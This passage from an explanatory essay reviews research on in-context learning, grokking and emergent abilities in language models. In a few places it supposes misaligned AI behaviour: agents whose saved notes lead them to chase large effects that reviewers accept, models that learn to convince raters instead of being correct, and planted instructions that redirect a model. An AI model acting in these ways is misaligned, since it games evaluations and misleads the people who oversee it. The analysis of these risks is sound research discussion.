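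The two abilities are still related. Many function vector heads started out as induction heads and changed during training, and Yin and Steinhardt never saw the reverse. They speculate that the simpler mechanism helps the model learn the more complex one. Induction heads also remain essential for tasks that depend on repetition. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that without induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance on artificial token sequences, and a 3-billion-parameter model did only somewhat better.

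The representation of the task is also less stable than the name "function vector" suggests. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (Li, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) found that representations that can transfer the task to another copy of the model form only at certain tokens, while a simpler signal of the task type persists throughout the prompt.

### Data that make the ability appear and fade

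*Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) traced in-context learning to the training data. The experiments used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets. A transformer saw eight images with their labels and had to label a ninth. Because each character kept the same label throughout training, the network could either store the labels in its weights or look for a matching character in the context. The test used two unfamiliar characters, labeled 0 and 1 at random, so only the context could help.

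In-context learning appeared only when the data contained many rare characters and were bursty, meaning that a character that appeared once in a sequence tended to appear there again. Language has both properties, since a rare name may be absent from most documents and appear many times in one. At first the networks learned either from context or in their weights, but they did both when a few characters were very common and the rest formed a long tail, with about the same skew as words in natural languages. Recurrent networks of the same size never learned from context on these data, so the architecture matters too.

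In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023), Singh, Chan and colleagues trained the same kind of network for up to 50 million steps, about 100 times as long. In-context learning appeared and then faded while the training loss continued to fall. The network gradually switched from looking up labels in the context to recalling them from its weights, even though looking them up already solved every training example. Deeper networks also lost the ability. Training on more characters slowed the fading, and a penalty on large weights seemed to prevent it. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), the ability lasted when the context contained the same image as the question. In the language models that Olsson and colleagues studied, in-context learning stayed level until training ended, so whether the ability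 fades depends on the data and the length of training.

### A threshold in the number of tasks

Arithmetic allows a more exact test of whether a network learns a task or recognizes it. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) defines each task by a hidden list of eight numbers, w. The prompt contains up to 16 pairs of an input x and an output y, where y = w·x plus random noise. The transformer must predict the output for another input. It trains on a fixed set of M tasks, with new inputs each time, and the researchers then test it on tasks outside that set.

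There are two ideal strategies. A network that recognizes tasks compares the examples with all M lists it knows and averages the lists, giving more weight to those that fit better. A network that learns tasks uses ridge regression, a standard method that estimates w from the examples alone:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

X holds the example inputs and y their outputs, σ² is the noise variance, and I is the identity matrix. Recognition gives the lowest possible training loss, while ridge regression performs best on new tasks.

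With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer recognized those tasks but failed on new ones. With more tasks, it moved gradually towards ridge regression. The researchers found a sharp change when they also varied the amount of training. More training pushed the transformer towards recognizing its training tasks when their number was below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768, and towards ridge regression when it was above. Two developers with slightly different data could therefore end up with very different systems after long training. The threshold rose with the size of the transformer, so a larger one needed more varied data to keep learning new tasks.

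It's strange that the network generalizes, because doing so means it hasn't reached the lowest training loss. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) explains this with kernel regression, a simpler method that predicts from fixed measures of similarity between inputs. As the data grow, kernel regression first learns the average of the training tasks. It then learns terms up to the third degree (products of up to three input values), which bring it close to ridge regression. Only later does it add higher-degree terms that pull its answers towards the nearest training task, so it generalizes before it memorizes.

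The same theory predicts that the shape of the set of tasks matters more than their number. When Turnbull and Simon removed the finer statistical irregularities from a set of training tasks, making it closer to a smooth Gaussian distribution, transformers memorized much later even though the number of tasks was the same. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) offers a compatible account, in which a network balances lower loss against the complexity of the solution. It also reports that in-context learning faded in networks that never formed induction heads, so competition between particular heads can't fully explain the fading.

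### The same stages in every run

*In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, December 2025) studies small transformers on a task in which the symbols have no fixed meaning. Each sequence lists products from a few groups, which are sets whose multiplication follows certain rules, and the element each letter stands for changes from one sequence to the next. If the prompt contains "dc = c", then d must be the identity, the element that leaves others unchanged, so the network can work out that "dp" equals p without having seen that product.

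The networks acquired their skills in the same order in every run:

- They learned where the equals signs and commas go.
- They learned which letters belong to the same group.
- They learned to copy a product from earlier in the sequence, and then to copy it with the two letters swapped. The loss dropped sharply here.
- They learned to use the identity and to rule out answers that other products had already taken. These two skills improved together and more gradually.
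- They began to chain several products together, but reached only about 60% accuracy.

Accuracy on questions that copying could not answer stayed low for some time, then rose abruptly. The later skills seem to build on copying, since a network has to find the relevant products before it can reason from them. Seeing the network master copying would have given a developer some warning of the later skills, at least if the developer had watched an earlier run.

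The skills carried over almost perfectly to eight-element groups that the networks had not trained on. They worked less well on quasigroups, which obey fewer rules, and failed on magmas, which need not obey any. The failure on magmas is unsurprising, because without rules the other products may give no information about a missing one. The networks had learned methods that hold for groups in general, and these worked to the extent that the rules they depend on still applied.

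### How far new tasks can be from old ones

A new group and a new regression problem still belong to a familiar family of tasks. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025), Goddard, Smith and colleagues trained transformers only on regression tasks whose hidden lists, seen as arrows in ten dimensions, pointed within a certain angle of a fixed direction. Once that angle reached about 120°, the networks did equally well in every direction, including the opposite one. In ten dimensions, a 120° cap contains about 94% of all directions, but some generalization began at 45°, where the cap contains less than 1%. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) proves that sufficiently diverse training can leave almost no error on a task that the training distribution could never have produced.

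Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, found much less success when the type of function changed. A GPT-2 model given an unfamiliar type of function tended to pick a familiar type and fit it to the examples as well as it could. The model was still learning, but within a fixed set of options. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, describe a way past that limit. If a plan divides an unfamiliar task into familiar steps, a model can handle each step from context, although its errors add up. In-context learning could then handle a very large number of new tasks, provided that something supplies the plan.

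Larger language models also struggle to use what they have just learned. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) placed unrelated words on a hidden grid and showed four open models, with 4 to 27 billion parameters, a long sequence of words made by moving from neighbor to neighbor. The models' activations came to reflect the grid's layout. The models then saw examples of a rule, such as "move two squares down", and had to apply it to another word. Accuracy on the smaller grid was about 40%, though guessing any neighbor would have scored about 30% on the rule of moving one square. Some models exceeded 75% when the prompt listed every word's coordinates, so they could often work out the rule but did not use their own representation of the grid. The strongest commercial reasoning models had some success but were still unreliable.

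### Notes, memory and prompt search

What a model learns from a prompt is lost when the conversation ends, unless something saves it. An agent, a model that uses tools over many steps, can write notes to a file and read them in a later session. Its software can also store records of earlier tasks and retrieve those that resemble the current one. Prompt search automates writing instructions by trying many versions on sample tasks and keeping those that score best. All these methods improve the system without changing its weights.

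*From Context to Skills* (2026) describes a system of this kind. Two agents, a Reasoner and a Challenger, develop written skills for working with unfamiliar material, without outside feedback. The system puts the Reasoner's skills in a short text file at the start of another model's instructions, and that model can use them as soon as it reads the file.

How much such a file can help depends on how well models learn from text. *CL-bench* (2026) tests this with 1,899 tasks that require knowledge found only in the material provided. GPT-5.1, the best model in the original evaluation, solved 23.7%. The score is low partly because an answer must meet all of a task's criteria, of which there are about 17 on average. A model that met each criterion 92% of the time, independently of the others, would solve about a quarter of tasks with 17 criteria. At 97%, it would solve about 60%, so a modest gain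 in reliability could look like a sudden jump in capability.

*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) explains many of the failures by separating what an answer should contain from the local rules it must follow. A long manual may scatter these rules among exceptions, data formats and logging requirements, and the question may not mention them. A model can then find the right facts and still give an unacceptable answer. Notes that collect the rules in one place would help.

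These 2026 results are better evidence about learning from one body of material than about gains that accumulate over months. Whether accumulation would be sudden depends on how the notes interact. Suppose each useful note removes 2% of the remaining failures. About 35 notes would then remove half of the original failures and about 70 would remove three quarters, so progress would be steady, with diminishing returns. It would speed up only if the notes also helped the agent write better notes. Wrong notes would hinder progress, since an agent may repeat a recorded mistake in every later task.

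A sudden gain could come more easily from a new model that is better at using an agent's stored notes. If an agent finds the right note 80% of the time and applies it correctly 50% of the time, it gets 40% of the possible benefit. A new model that does both 95% of the time would get about 90% from the same notes on its first day. The notes would have been a capability overhang, and the gain would be as broad as the range of tasks they cover. Developers could also copy the notes to thousands of agents within minutes, much faster than people pass skills to one another.

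### Where the aim comes from

In-context learning is the clearest case of a model gaining capabilities without a weight update, because anyone with the model can check that the weights are identical before and after. Any systematic difference in performance must therefore come from the prompt. Further training could change a system's skills and aims at the same time, whereas in-context learning leaves unchanged whatever aims the weights encode and the way the network turns a prompt into behavior.

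The context then determines much of what the system aims to do in a conversation. The same weights will translate a contract or look for loopholes in it, depending on the request. The mechanisms behind this can work the same way whether or not the context is correct. Todd and colleagues found one head that did most of the copying in their algebra network. When they added an incorrect product to the prompt, the head raised the probability of both the false answer and the true one. A planted instruction or a mistaken note can redirect a language model in a similar way.

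The weights still influence which task the model infers from the prompt. Below Raventós and colleagues' threshold, a network given a new regression problem treated it as one of the problems from its training. It carried out the wrong task competently, which is goal misgeneralization on a small scale. A language model given an unusual request may likewise do the most similar familiar task instead.

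Olsson and colleagues raised the more speculative worry that a network could carry out a hidden optimization of its own while it processes a long context. They saw in-context learning as an obvious way for this to happen in future systems and left open whether it happens already. Saved notes could also carry an aim from one task to the next. If an agent records that reviewers accept any analysis with a large effect, it may start to look for large effects even though no training run taught it to. Prompt search can produce the same result by keeping whatever instructions raise the score. Because an aim of this kind is written in words, people can read the file and delete the line, which nobody can yet do reliably with an aim in the weights.

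## Grokking: delayed generalization, since 2022

A neural network can keep changing long after it answers every training example correctly. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers that first memorized their training data and then, after a long delay, learned to answer questions they had never seen. The researchers named this effect grokking. Unlike in-context learning, which gives a model new abilities without changing its weights, grokking changes the weights, but it does so after the training score has stopped improving, so the score doesn't reveal the change.

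### Filling in a table

The task resembles Sudoku in that the network had to fill in the missing entries of a table. Each table covered one operation, such as division modulo 97. In arithmetic modulo 97, numbers wrap around after 96, so 90 + 10 is 3. The researchers trained the network on some of the entries and tested it on the rest. They represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the input didn't indicate that 5 comes after 4.

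In the best-known run, the network was trained on half of the division table, about 4,700 entries, and got nearly all of them right within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the hidden half stayed close to chance until about step 100,000 and didn't become almost perfect until nearly step 1,000,000. The rise took up most of the run, though it looks sudden on a logarithmic time axis.

The delay depends on how much of the table the network is trained on. With plenty of entries, accuracy on the visible and hidden parts rises almost together. With fewer, accuracy on the hidden part still reaches 100% but takes much longer. For one operation, combining rearrangements of five objects, Power and colleagues trained networks on 25–30% of the table and found that each percentage point removed increased the median time by 40–50%, so cutting the share from 30% to 25% multiplies the time by five to eight. On some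 operations the networks never generalized. For x³ + xy² + y, networks trained on 95% of the table still only memorized those entries.

Weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly toward zero at each step, helped the most of the methods tried. It more than halved the data the networks needed to generalize, compared with most other methods. Yet the million-step division run used no weight decay, which is hard to explain under several later theories.

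### Addition as rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what a network learns when it groks. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network learned to treat the numbers as positions on a clock with 113 hours and to add by turning the hand further.

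The network first converts each number a into an angle w·a, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. It stores the sine and cosine of that angle. To add two angles, it uses the identities taught in school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Finally, it gives every possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

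A cosine peaks at 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the score is highest when c equals a + b modulo 113. For example, 100 + 30 is 130, which wraps around to 17. With k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and the wrong answer 18 scores 0.998, so a small error could put 18 ahead. The network widens the gap by adding the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, 17 scores 5 and 18 scores about −2, because the five waves peak together only at the right answer.

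To check this account, the researchers deleted frequencies from the network's output. Deleting any one of the five greatly increased the loss. Deleting everything except the five reduced it by 70%, so the rest of the output was mostly noise.

Other networks learn the same method. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports it in an image generator that adds numbers shown as pictures. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that networks that learn modular multiplication turn it into addition. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their product is 3⁵, which is 5, and the network only has to add the exponents. Earlier analyses found a jumble of frequencies in such networks because they looked for the wrong pattern.

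### Gradual change behind a flat test score

Once they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could track its growth through training with two progress measures, quantities that change smoothly before the visible jump. Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the five key frequencies remain in its output, so it falls as the rotation method improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples after the researchers delete those five frequencies. It rises as the network comes to depend on rotation rather than memory. The measures divide training into three phases (an epoch is one pass through the training data):

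| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | falls | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | low and flat | high and flat | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

The network built most of the general method during the 8,000 epochs in which its test score barely moved. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), noise from the memorized answers masked the new method at first. The test score jumped when weight decay removed the memorized answers.

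So a change that looks sudden from outside can be gradual inside the network, and in principle someone could anticipate it. Nanda and colleagues could not have done so in this case, because both measures use the frequencies of the finished network. The researchers learned these only after training, and another run may settle on different ones. They also had no way to tell in advance when the test score would jump.

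### Why the general solution wins, and why it wins late

If memorizing already gives a nearly perfect training score, it's unclear why training should move on to anything else. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, look for the reason in weight decay. (Varma was one of the DeepMind researchers who had split the sharp left turn into separate claims the year before.) With weight decay, training minimizes

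prediction loss + (λ/2) × (sum of squared weights)

where λ sets the strength of the decay. A circuit, meaning a part of the network that carries out one computation, is efficient if it produces confident answers with small weights. Varma and colleagues argue that grokking occurs when a memorizing circuit and a generalizing circuit both fit the training data, the generalizing one is more efficient, and the network learns it more slowly. Memorization comes first because it is quick. Training can then lower the total by moving weight from the memorizing circuit to the generalizing one. In a small simulation, test loss never fell if the researchers made the generalizing circuit less efficient, and it fell at once if both circuits learned at the same speed.

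The squared weight needed for memorizing grows with the number of examples, while a general rule needs the same amount however many it covers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that memorizing takes one unit of squared weight per example and the general rule takes 1,000 units. Memorizing then needs less squared weight than the rule below 1,000 examples and more above. Varma and colleagues call this crossover the critical dataset size. They confirmed both trends by training some networks on random labels, which can only be memorized, and others on enough data that almost all of the output came from the rotation method.

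The theory also predicted that a network that has grokked should go back to memorizing if it trains further on a subset smaller than the critical size, because memorizing is then more efficient again. To test this, the researchers trained networks on the full addition table and then on small parts of it. Accuracy on the rest of the table fell to nearly zero once the part was small enough. Nobody had reported this effect before, and they named it ungrokking. As the theory predicted, the subset size at which it happened hardly depended on the strength of weight decay. Near the critical size, at least 6 of 200 runs showed a late rise to only middling accuracy. Continued training on a narrow dataset could make a model lose a general skill in the same way, and perfect answers on that dataset would hide the loss.

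Weight decay can't fully explain grokking, since the original division run had none. Varma and colleagues accept this and suggest that something else in the training process also favors efficient circuits. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) propose a different cause in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*. They found networks that grokked without weight decay while their weights grew, the opposite of what the efficiency account describes.

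Their explanation starts from a known approximation. A network can often fit its data while its weights w stay near their starting values w₀, and its output for an input x is then roughly

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x)·(w − w₀)

The gradient ∇f(w₀, x) measures how strongly each weight affects the network's output at the start of training. In the "lazy" regime, these sensitivities act as a fixed set of features, and training changes only how the network combines them. In the "rich" regime, training also changes the features. Kumar and colleagues argue that grokking is a late transition from the lazy regime to the rich one. They argue that it requires starting features that suit the task badly, a network that begins in the lazy regime, and a dataset large enough to make generalizing possible but not so large that fitting it already means generalizing. To learn a quadratic function of 100 inputs,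 for instance, a lazy network needs on the order of 100² = 10,000 examples and a rich one on the order of 100, so grokking can happen with dataset sizes between the two.

Multiplying the network's output by a large constant makes it lazier. Raising the constant lengthened the delay, and lowering it in the same type of one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied shortened the delay until it vanished. The size of the jump therefore depends as much on how the network is set up as on the task.

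A third account deals with the timing and sharpness of the switch. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, proved that the switch is sharp for a broad class of networks with large starting weights and a little weight decay. Let α be the factor by which someone enlarges the starting weights. Weight decay shrinks them, so that after time t their scale is about α·e^(−λt), while their direction hardly changes. As long as that scale is large, a tiny change of direction is enough to fit the data, and the network stays lazy. The scale falls to about 1 at

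t = (1/λ) ln α

and the network then starts to look for the solution with the smallest weights. Halving λ doubles the wait, and so does squaring α. As α grows, the switch takes up a smaller and smaller fraction of the wait. Without weight decay, the networks in their addition experiments still generalized perfectly in the end, but the change was no longer sharp.

This proof doesn't guarantee that the late solution is better. Lyu and colleagues built a dataset on which the early, lazy solution generalizes but the late, small-weight solution does not. A network trained on it reached perfect training and test accuracy, and then its test accuracy suddenly fell, which they call misgrokking.

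The accounts overlap considerably, because large initial weights put a network in the lazy regime and weight decay can bring it out. Researchers still dispute how much the size of the weights contributes to grokking, and *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) described its causal role as unclear.

### Theories of the delay in 2026

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, defend the role of weight size and put a number on the delay. Up to a constant factor, the number of steps between memorizing and generalizing is

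(1/(ηλ)) × ln(V_mem/V_gen)

where η is the learning rate and V_mem and V_gen are the sums of squared weights after memorizing and after generalizing. In their experiments V_mem was 7.5 to 28.5 times V_gen. If ηλ is 0.001, the formula gives about 2,000 to 3,350 steps. Across 293 runs, the delay shrank as predicted when they raised the learning rate or the weight decay. From measurements at the moment of memorization, they could predict the delay with an average error of 35%. That is an actual forecast of a jump, which Nanda and colleagues did not have, though only for tasks already known to grok. Truong and colleagues also prove that no delay can occur unless the memorizing solution has the larger weights. Since the proof assumes weight decay, it doesn't conflict with the runs in which Kumar and colleagues used none.

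Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, study a model simple enough to solve with pen and paper:

output = u·v·x₁ + w·z

The input x₁ is a faint but perfectly reliable signal, equal to the correct label (+1 or −1) times a small number ε. The inputs z are random noise. The model soon reaches high training accuracy by using chance correlations between the noise and the training labels. Meanwhile, the product u·v grows in proportion to its own size and to ε, so it starts very slowly and takes a time of order 1/ε to matter. The faintness of the signal therefore delays generalization, producing grokking without weight decay.

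Weight decay can even prevent grokking here. The real signal ends up at a fraction 1 − λ/(εq) of its full strength, or at zero if that fraction is negative. Here q is roughly the share of the training labels' pattern that the noise cannot fit. With 400 examples and 360 noise inputs, q is about 0.1. If ε = 0.01, then λ = 0.0001 leaves 90% of the signal and λ = 0.001 leaves none. Gning and Dohmatob conclude that similar learning curves can have quite different causes, so a long plateau followed by a rise doesn't by itself identify the mechanism. This is a reason to be careful about applying the word "grokking" to larger systems, including to plateaus and jumps in reinforcement learning.

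### Larger models and ordinary language

Grokking in the strict sense requires a network to memorize its training data before it generalizes. Language models usually see each text about once during pretraining, so they have little chance to memorize most of it. The small experiments also suggest that a large corpus makes grokking less likely, because training and test accuracy rise together when there is more data. A language model is therefore unlikely to grok its whole corpus at once.

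Grokking is also weaker outside simple arithmetic. *Omnigrok* (2022) reports it on handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, but only in a slightly unusual setup, and the effect was less dramatic than in arithmetic. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) reports that it weakens even in modular addition as the number of terms increases from two to five.

Model size affects whether grokking occurs. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured how long small transformers take to learn division modulo a prime and how long they take to memorize an equal amount of random data. Small models generalized without delay, even when they had room to memorize the whole training set, because memorizing would have taken them longer. Larger models are faster at both, but at first memorizing speeds up more. By Song and Ye's fitted formulas for the prime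 113, a model with 150,000 parameters takes about 880 epochs to memorize and 170 to generalize. A model with a million parameters takes about 7 and 21, so it memorizes first and groks. By the same formulas, the two times become equal again near 5 million parameters, and beyond that the delay should disappear.

Grokking thus occurs only within a range of model sizes, and that range narrows as the prime, and with it the dataset, grows. The formulas, fitted to primes up to 139, predicted that no model size would grok consistently beyond about 168. The real boundary was somewhat higher. Song and Ye found consistent grokking at 173, 181 and 191, but at 193, 197 and 199 no model size showed a delay in all ten of its runs. If the trend held beyond these tiny problems, bigger models and datasets would make this kind of jump rarer, but a trend over a few dozen primes is a weak basis for predictions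 about language models.

Two research teams have looked for grokking directly in language models. In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) studied ten copies of OLMoE saved during training. OLMoE has 7 billion parameters, and each of its layers contains many "experts", only some of which process a given token. They counted a training text as memorized once its loss fell and stayed low, and matched groups of these texts to similar benchmark questions. The model memorized different groups at different times, and became able to answer the related questions only later. The delay was longer for groups it memorized late. After the loss leveled off, the model increasingly sent similar texts through the same experts, which suggests that it was replacing separate solutions with shared ones.

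I would not rely heavily on the suddenness in Li and colleagues' study. They sorted benchmark questions by when the model began to answer them consistently, and any group picked that way will show a rise at that point. They also tested only ten copies of the model, which show a long training run only coarsely. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) add in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* that Li and colleagues fine-tuned each copy before testing it, so the fine-tuning may account for some of the results.

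Their own study avoids fine-tuning. They trained models of 35 to 130 million parameters on web text and tested them on pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". A model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. The researchers separated the pairs whose key phrase ("this sketch" or "this sketches") had appeared word for word in the training text from the rest. On five grammatical patterns, the models reached 80% accuracy 100 to 900 training steps earlier on the familiar phrases than on the unfamiliar ones. The overall training loss fell smoothly throughout.

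This effect is much milder than the one in modular division, where the delay was about a thousand times as long as memorization. It also comes from a selected sample, because Muckatira and colleagues started with 67 sets of sentence pairs and kept only those in which a delay would be measurable. A sixth eligible set showed no delay. Random splits of the same sizes did not reproduce the delay, but it could still have a simpler explanation. Phrases that occur in the training text probably contain more common words, and a model may learn common words first.

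### How sudden and how broad

In grokking, test accuracy rises abruptly over training steps, while measures of the network's internals change gradually. The delay before the rise can be lengthened or removed by changing the starting weights, the output scale or the amount of data. Grokking differs from abrupt drops in training loss because the training loss is already low when test accuracy rises.

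The gain is narrow in every experiment so far. A network that groks addition modulo 113, for example, has learned only that one addition table. Varma and colleagues think generalization comes suddenly because arithmetic has a general solution that networks learn slowly and a memorized one that they learn quickly, with nothing in between. Language draws on spelling, grammar and arithmetic, among other skills, and they expect the circuits for these to differ widely in efficiency and in how quickly they develop. The staggered timing in OLMoE fits that expectation. Skills that each appear abruptly, but at different times, would add up to gradual progress. Kangaslahti and colleagues found a similar pattern of sudden drops hidden beneath smooth loss curves.

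A broad jump would require many skills to depend on the same late-forming component, as in a capability overhang. Grokking shows that a component can form late and unnoticed, but none of these experiments found one that many different skills depended on.

### Two solutions, one training score

At step 50,000 of the division run, the network had memorized the half of the table it was trained on. By step 1,000,000, it could also fill in the other half. Its training accuracy was nearly perfect at both points. Daniel Filan, introducing a podcast interview with Varma, describes the memorizing network as one that achieves its training goal in a way that fails to generalize. Both solutions meet the same training objective, so training loss does not show which one the network has learned. Telling them apart requires testing the network on held-out examples, measuring the size of its weights, or intervening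 on it, as is done to compute excluded loss.

The same reasoning applies to learned objectives, since equal reward does not show whether a model's objective is to answer correctly or to convince its raters. Ungrokking and misgrokking also show that a network can replace one solution with a worse one late in training while its training answers stay correct. So when the reward levels off, a developer can't assume that the mechanism producing it has stopped changing.

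Beyond that point, grokking is only an analogy. A network that adds two numbers has no aim that could differ from its training objective, and none of these experiments measured one. Memorization is also easy to detect because it fails on ordinary held-out examples. But a model that aims to convince its raters would pass such a test, since the same behavior would score well on the held-out questions.

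The analogy is weakest in predicting which solution a network will learn. In modular addition, the simple general rule is also the correct one, so weight decay pushes the network toward what its developers want. A model trained on human ratings could learn to be right or to convince the raters. Both aims are general, and the theory of grokking gives no reason to expect the intended one to be simpler. If convincing the raters were simpler, weight decay would favor it.

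## Emergent abilities with scale, from 2022 to 2026

Grokking happens while a single network trains, whereas the debate about emergent abilities began with comparisons between trained networks of different sizes. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating the smaller models' scores would not predict it. On a graph of performance against training compute, scores stay near chance over a wide range of compute and then rise well above it.

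"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" (Wei et al., 2022) includes a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 scored close to zero until it reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA until it reached 68 billion. On another test, Word in Context, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing even at 175 billion parameters. Brown and colleagues, who developed GPT-3, suspected that the cause was its left-to-right reading, and suggested trying a model of similar size that reads in both directions. Google's PaLM also reads left to right, but it beat chance at 540 billion parameters, with about eight times GPT-3's training compute.

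The scale at which an ability emerges can vary between models. The 62-billion-parameter PaLM model beat chance on 14 tasks where the largest LaMDA and GPT-3 models, both more than twice its size, performed close to chance. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data as one possible reason.

Researchers use the word "emergent" in different senses, which has caused some confusion. In *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, Steinhardt (2022) used it for any qualitative change caused by a quantitative increase, and kept "phase transition" for the sharp ones. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) object in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that in other sciences the term means a system has reorganized, suddenly or not, so that it can be described more simply. They think few claims about language models meet that standard. Havlík (2025) argues in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*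 that the models do show genuine emergence, because their abilities come from many simple units working together. For judging the risk of a sudden jump in general capability, the definition matters less than how steeply abilities rise and how many rise together.

### How scoring can turn smooth progress into a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the jumps may come from the way researchers score the answers. Under exact match, a common scoring rule, a model earns a point only if every token of its answer is correct. If it gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, then an answer of L tokens is entirely correct with probability p^L. For a ten-token answer:

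| Accuracy per token | Exact-match rate | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

Per-token accuracy rises by about a quarter from the top row to the bottom, while the exact-match rate rises eightfold. Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* points out that exact match penalizes a sum that is off by one digit as much as one that is off by a billion digits.

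Multiple-choice tests also have a cutoff, because the model earns the point only if it gives the correct option the highest probability. On a question with four options, a rise in the correct option's probability from 24% to 26% can change the score from zero to one.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, using models from the GPT-3 family. Performance seemed to jump with model size when they scored answers by exact match, but it improved smoothly when they counted the wrong tokens in the same outputs. They also added test questions, because a test with 100 questions can't measure an accuracy of 0.1%. With the larger test, they found that even the smallest models did better than chance.

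"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also analyzes BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that had supplied many of the claimed jumps. Two of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice, accounted for over 92% of the emergent abilities that an earlier survey had marked by hand. The researchers also produced jumps on purpose in image networks. The networks' error in reconstructing pictures fell smoothly with size, but an ability seemed to appear suddenly when the researchers counted only pictures with an error below a chosen cutoff.

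The paper disputes the earlier evidence for emergent abilities in language models but states that the models may still have them. Stanford HAI's article goes further, with a section titled "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable". *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still presents the suddenness of these abilities as contested.

### What the scoring explanation leaves standing

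Some tasks require every step to be right. A payment with one wrong digit in the account number goes to the wrong person, and a proof with one false step is invalid. Exact match measures what matters for these tasks, so users experience a real jump in usefulness even if the model improved smoothly. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, raises the question of whether such an ability should still count as emergent. A measure that improves smoothly helps with safety only if someone knows which measure to watch.

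The formula also limits how steep the rise can be. Accuracy per token is e^(−loss), where the loss is the model's average loss on the tokens of the answer, so the exact-match rate is about

e^(−L × loss)

For accuracy to rise from 10% to 90%, L × loss has to fall from 2.3 to 0.105, a factor of 22 whatever the answer length L. If the loss falls as a power of model size, a longer answer moves the rise to larger models but doesn't make it steeper when model size is plotted on a logarithmic scale.

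For example, Krakauer and colleagues cite three-digit addition accuracies of 1%, 8% and 80% for models with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters, which looks like a leap at the end. The negative logarithms of these accuracies, which estimate L × loss, are 4.6, 2.5 and 0.22. They scale as model size to the power of about −0.8 over the first interval and −0.9 over the second, so the three models lie close to a single power law. Extrapolating from the two smaller models would have given a forecast of about 72% for the largest, although this calculation is made in hindsight and a small error in the 1% figure would change it considerably. Most of the apparent leap comes from the wide gap between 13 and 175 billion parameters.

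As models grow, loss on addition falls much faster than average loss on ordinary text. The scoring rule doesn't explain this difference, so something else must cause it.

Some tasks also require a minimum model size. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer can't solve at a given difficulty unless it has enough layers. Wei and colleagues had suggested that a reasoning task with many sequential steps may need about as many layers. A more lenient scoring rule would not remove such a limit, but a model may get around it by writing out its intermediate steps.

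### Thresholds in pretraining loss

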